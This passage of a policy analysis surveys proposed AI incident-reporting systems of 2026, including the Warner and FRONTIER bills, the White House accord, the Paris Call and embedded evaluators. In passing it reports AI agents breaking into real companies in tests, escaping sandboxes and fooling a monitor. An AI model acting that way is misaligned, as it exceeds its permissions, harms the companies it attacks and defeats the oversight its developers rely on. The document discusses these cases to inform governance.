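The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released in July, sets out a voluntary reporting system in more detail. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) describes the system as modelled on the one used in aviation.

Reports would go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate developers. Companies, public bodies, campaign groups and academics could all report incidents, including ones they only suspected. The people who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki could therefore have filed a report.

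The bill defines a safety incident broadly, as any event that "materially increases" the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. That includes near misses, and it might include a test machine left online by mistake, even if no model had yet used the connection. NIST would have 180 days to publish non-binding examples of what counts.

NIST would link all reports about one incident under a single identifier, identify causes and put suitable cases in a public database. This would have helped outsiders count the victims of Irregular's tests.

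Under the bill, NIST could not release reports under freedom of information laws, and a developer would not lose any existing privilege or trade secret protection by submitting one. But submitting a report would not create any new privilege. Suppose a developer sends NIST a lawyer's confidential memo and an engineer's account of the same break-in. If the victim sues, the memo stays privileged, but the victim's lawyer can still demand the engineer's account from the developer. A hospital that writes a similar account for its patient safety organization can usually refuse to hand it over.

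The reporting section also offers no immunity, so it lacks the waiver that gives pilots a personal reason to write to NASA. A developer would mainly gain goodwill and a better database. NIST would also have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, which would give it a chance to comment. The bill is much stricter about testing. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for violations.

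### The blocked bill and a proposed review board

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. This quick procedure fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz of Texas did. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill after the November elections.

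The objection does not show how a majority would have voted. Cruz also did not oppose all legislation on the subject. Earlier that month he had been working with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a proposal about catastrophic AI risks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

A bipartisan bill in November proposed a government board to review cyber and AI incidents. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, links the bill to a series of technology outages and notes that legislators also proposed safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use. The board could investigate one AI company's failure and tell every other company what to check, as the Chemical Safety Board does for refineries. How well it worked would depend on whether it could compel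 evidence, and even with subpoena power, the Chemical Safety Board was held up by Transocean for nearly four years.

### Compulsory notice to the federal government

OpenAI has supported making developers notify the government, at least indirectly. In September its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company favoured a framework by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, Claims Journal reported. The framework appears to be the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports, write the detailed rules and license outside bodies that verify developers' work.

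Developers would thus report to the official who regulates them, an arrangement pilots refused to use in 1975. A legal duty to report makes this less of a problem because developers cannot opt out. But they can still write as little as the law allows, as they already can in California.

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to write safety frameworks and report incidents, and would still let states pass stronger laws. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the government could impose civil penalties and use emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

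When the sponsors announced the outline, they did not mention any protection for developers that report early. The emergency power may make such protection more necessary. A developer that expects its report to lead to a shutdown order has a reason to keep investigating until it is certain, even though an early warning would help other developers more. The sponsors are still asking experts for comments, so they could address this in the final text.

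Beyer also co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety, which started the same day with 26 members, seven of them Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers after an incident. Such a briefing could spread a lesson within days, but a caucus is informal and cannot make a company attend.

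None of these bills seems likely to pass soon. Any that remain unfinished will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The White House accord and the companies' own standards body

On the day that Cruz blocked Warner's bill, President Trump and AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Two weeks before the signing, Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the White House meeting and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

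Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, under deadlines the White House set that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will check compliance with them.

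Neither deadline concerns incident reports, but an auditor who has read a disclosure by a client's competitor can ask whether the client has searched for the same fault and can examine the search. If the January standards included that question, they would come close to requiring retrospective reviews at all six companies. A company that broke a voluntary promise would risk embarrassment and the President's displeasure, but not a fine under the accord.

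On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, is more favourable to voluntary commitments. It describes the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", released by the White House and leading developers, as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions unanswered.

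Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could move faster than Congress. Its members could agree that when one of them discloses a fault, the others will check their own systems for it within a month and send the results to the body's staff.

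The companies would have some reason to comply, because one developer's disaster could lead to strict laws for all of them. But unlike INPO, their new body would have no federal regulator behind it, and its rules would not bind developers that stayed out.

### Singapore's pilot and the Paris Call

At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested an international trial of AI incident reporting. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then explore ways to exchange it securely. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Wong cited aviation as a model and wanted to learn from near misses as well as incidents.

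Wong also pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, while businesses and governments that use AI see failures themselves. A hospital or a bank has less reason than the developer to keep quiet about a model's mistake, but it usually can't see how the developer trained the model, so its report would more often lead to an investigation than explain the cause.

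Governments have much to do before they can exchange reports routinely. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also calls for coordinated incident reporting. It comes from a programme of the World Internet Conference whose contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, so there is at least some interest in the idea among Chinese companies.

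On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, although their models were among those that broke into real companies during Irregular's tests. The United States and China did not sign either.

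### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a developer can look at its records themselves instead of waiting for a report. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

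The terms differ, as the two companies describe them in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026):

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR employees; other evaluators get less | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope |
| Can the company stop a report? | No, in METR's case | The assessors publish independently |
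| What it may remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Delays | Not among the powers it announced | It may ask for them |

Redactions can remove the details that another developer needs to start searching its own systems. Evaluators could limit the damage by marking each redaction and stating whether it affects their conclusions, as METR did in its report on the Hugging Face breach.

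Delaying disclosure can do just as much harm. If OpenAI asked for 30 days to fix a flaw and its assessor agreed, other developers with the same flaw would remain exposed during that time. A short private warning to them would solve most of this problem, if the assessor's agreement allowed it.

METR now works inside both companies. If it sees a fault at one, it will know what to look for at the other, much as Irregular could check every client's records. It may not be free to tell the second company why it is looking, but it could probably search if its agreed scope covered that kind of fault.

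The comparison with bank examiners makes oversight of the companies look stronger than it is. The evaluators have access to Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement, whereas bank examiners work for public agencies, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot end their access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

All these arrangements depend on employees willing to point out problems. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

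OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

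The public evidence does not show who is right. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still share something the company had forbidden, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have embarrassed it. Either way, other employees have probably become more careful. If they can't tell what they may share, the safest course is to tell evaluators less than the rules allow.

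The law gives staff limited help. California's SB 53 protects those who work on the most serious risks if they take certain concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. Legislators could add evaluators that a developer has let in, and developers could put in writing what staff may tell these evaluators. OpenAI had a good opportunity to put this in writing in November, when METR became one of its embedded assessors about five weeks after the dismissals.

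### Where the proposals stood in early December

| Proposal | Status | Who would receive accounts | Why a developer would take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's recommendations | Published in September | Presumably the state and EU offices that already take reports | Legal duty, with smaller penalties for candour |
| Warner's July bill | Not passed | NIST | Mostly goodwill |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | A new official in the Commerce Department | Legal duty |
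| SAFE AI Act | Outline only | The federal government | Legal duty and civil penalties |
| White House accord | Signed; first deadline 31 December | Outside auditors | Its public promise to the President |
| Companies' standards body | Planned | Presumably the body's staff | To avoid a disaster that hurts all developers |
| Singapore's pilot | Proposed | Participating countries | To learn from failures elsewhere |
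| Paris Call | Signed | Other signatories | Its public promise |
| Embedded evaluators | Agreed at two companies | The evaluators | Credibility |

### Would legal protection shield negligence?

Critics of safe harbours worry that a careless developer could skimp on its sandboxes, report each break-in promptly and pay a reduced penalty. That risk depends on the size of the reduction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that proper precautions cost a developer 10, and that skipping them raises the chance of a break-in by 20 percentage points, with a fine of 100 for a break-in. Skipping the precautions costs 20 on average, so the developer takes them. If a safe harbour cuts the fine by 40 per cent, the average cost of skipping them falls to 12, and the developer still takes them. If it cuts the fine by 60 per cent, that cost falls to 8, and the developer saves money by skipping them.

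If victims could also sue the developer for 30 after a break-in, skipping the precautions would cost it another 6 on average. That would raise the total to 14 under the larger reduction, and the developer would take the precautions again. A government can therefore offer a more generous safe harbour if it leaves victims free to sue.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and colleagues proposed protecting companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". Under a narrow reading, a victim could not sue over the report but could still sue over the break-in and demand the original transcripts, as an injured patient can demand a medical chart. A legislature could also copy the FAA and exclude deliberate violations and recent repeat offenders from the protection. These limits answer most of the objection, but they also make the protection less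 attractive to developers, who may fear the remaining lawsuits most.

### Would competition law stop developers from sharing?

Lehane said in September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an exemption from competition law. He gave the example of airlines, which have long helped each other with safety.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy data. According to Claims Journal, legislators had added it to the annual defence bill by mid-September. The exemption would clearly cover an account of the Hugging Face breach. It fits accidental training on the chain of thought less well, because that involved no loss of control and no attacker.

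Lehane is probably right about plain descriptions of faults, which are of no use for fixing prices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for restraint in developing the most advanced systems, but an agreement between competitors to delay their products is riskier because a court could treat it as an illegal limit on competition. If developers discuss faults and delays in the same meetings, their lawyers may restrict what they say about either. They could reduce the risk by sending incident reports through a third party that removes product plans and release dates.

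### Would published details help attackers?

An account of how an agent broke out of a sandbox could help an attacker target a company that runs the same software. Developers also train models on public text, so a detailed description of how agents fooled a monitor might teach later models to do the same.

Software companies have dealt with a similar problem for decades by telling the maker of a faulty product first and publishing later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days before publishing. OpenAI followed this custom in July when it told the supplier of its internal software service about a flaw. The custom works less well for training and testing faults, because nobody knows in advance which developers have them.

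A developer can usually start searching its own systems for a similar problem without the dangerous details. The main fact in Anthropic's July disclosure, that the tests had been online, was of little use to an attacker. The exact commands could be shared privately with engineers who had found signs of the same problem.

### What if a government closes the board?

Opponents of a public board can point to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered created in 2021 to review cyber incidents. Its members came from government and industry, and the Trump administration dismissed them in January 2025 while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had entered American telephone networks. The Chemical Safety Board has survived Trump's repeated attempts to abolish it, largely because Congress created it by statute and kept funding it.

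A statute is therefore the obvious protection, but only a partial one, because a President can leave seats empty and Congress can cut the budget. A regulator can also lose its influence without closing. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposed federal evaluation of new models, which developers could ignore if the agency missed its deadline. The requirement would then bind developers only to the extent that the agency had enough staff to meet the deadline.

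The system would be harder to shut down if reports went to more than one recipient. If a federal board closed, the EU would still receive reports, and so would California, New York and Illinois unless Congress overrode their laws. This is one reason ARI and the other groups want federal rules to be a minimum, as Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer also propose. The companies' own standards body would be safe from a hostile President, but any member could weaken it by leaving.
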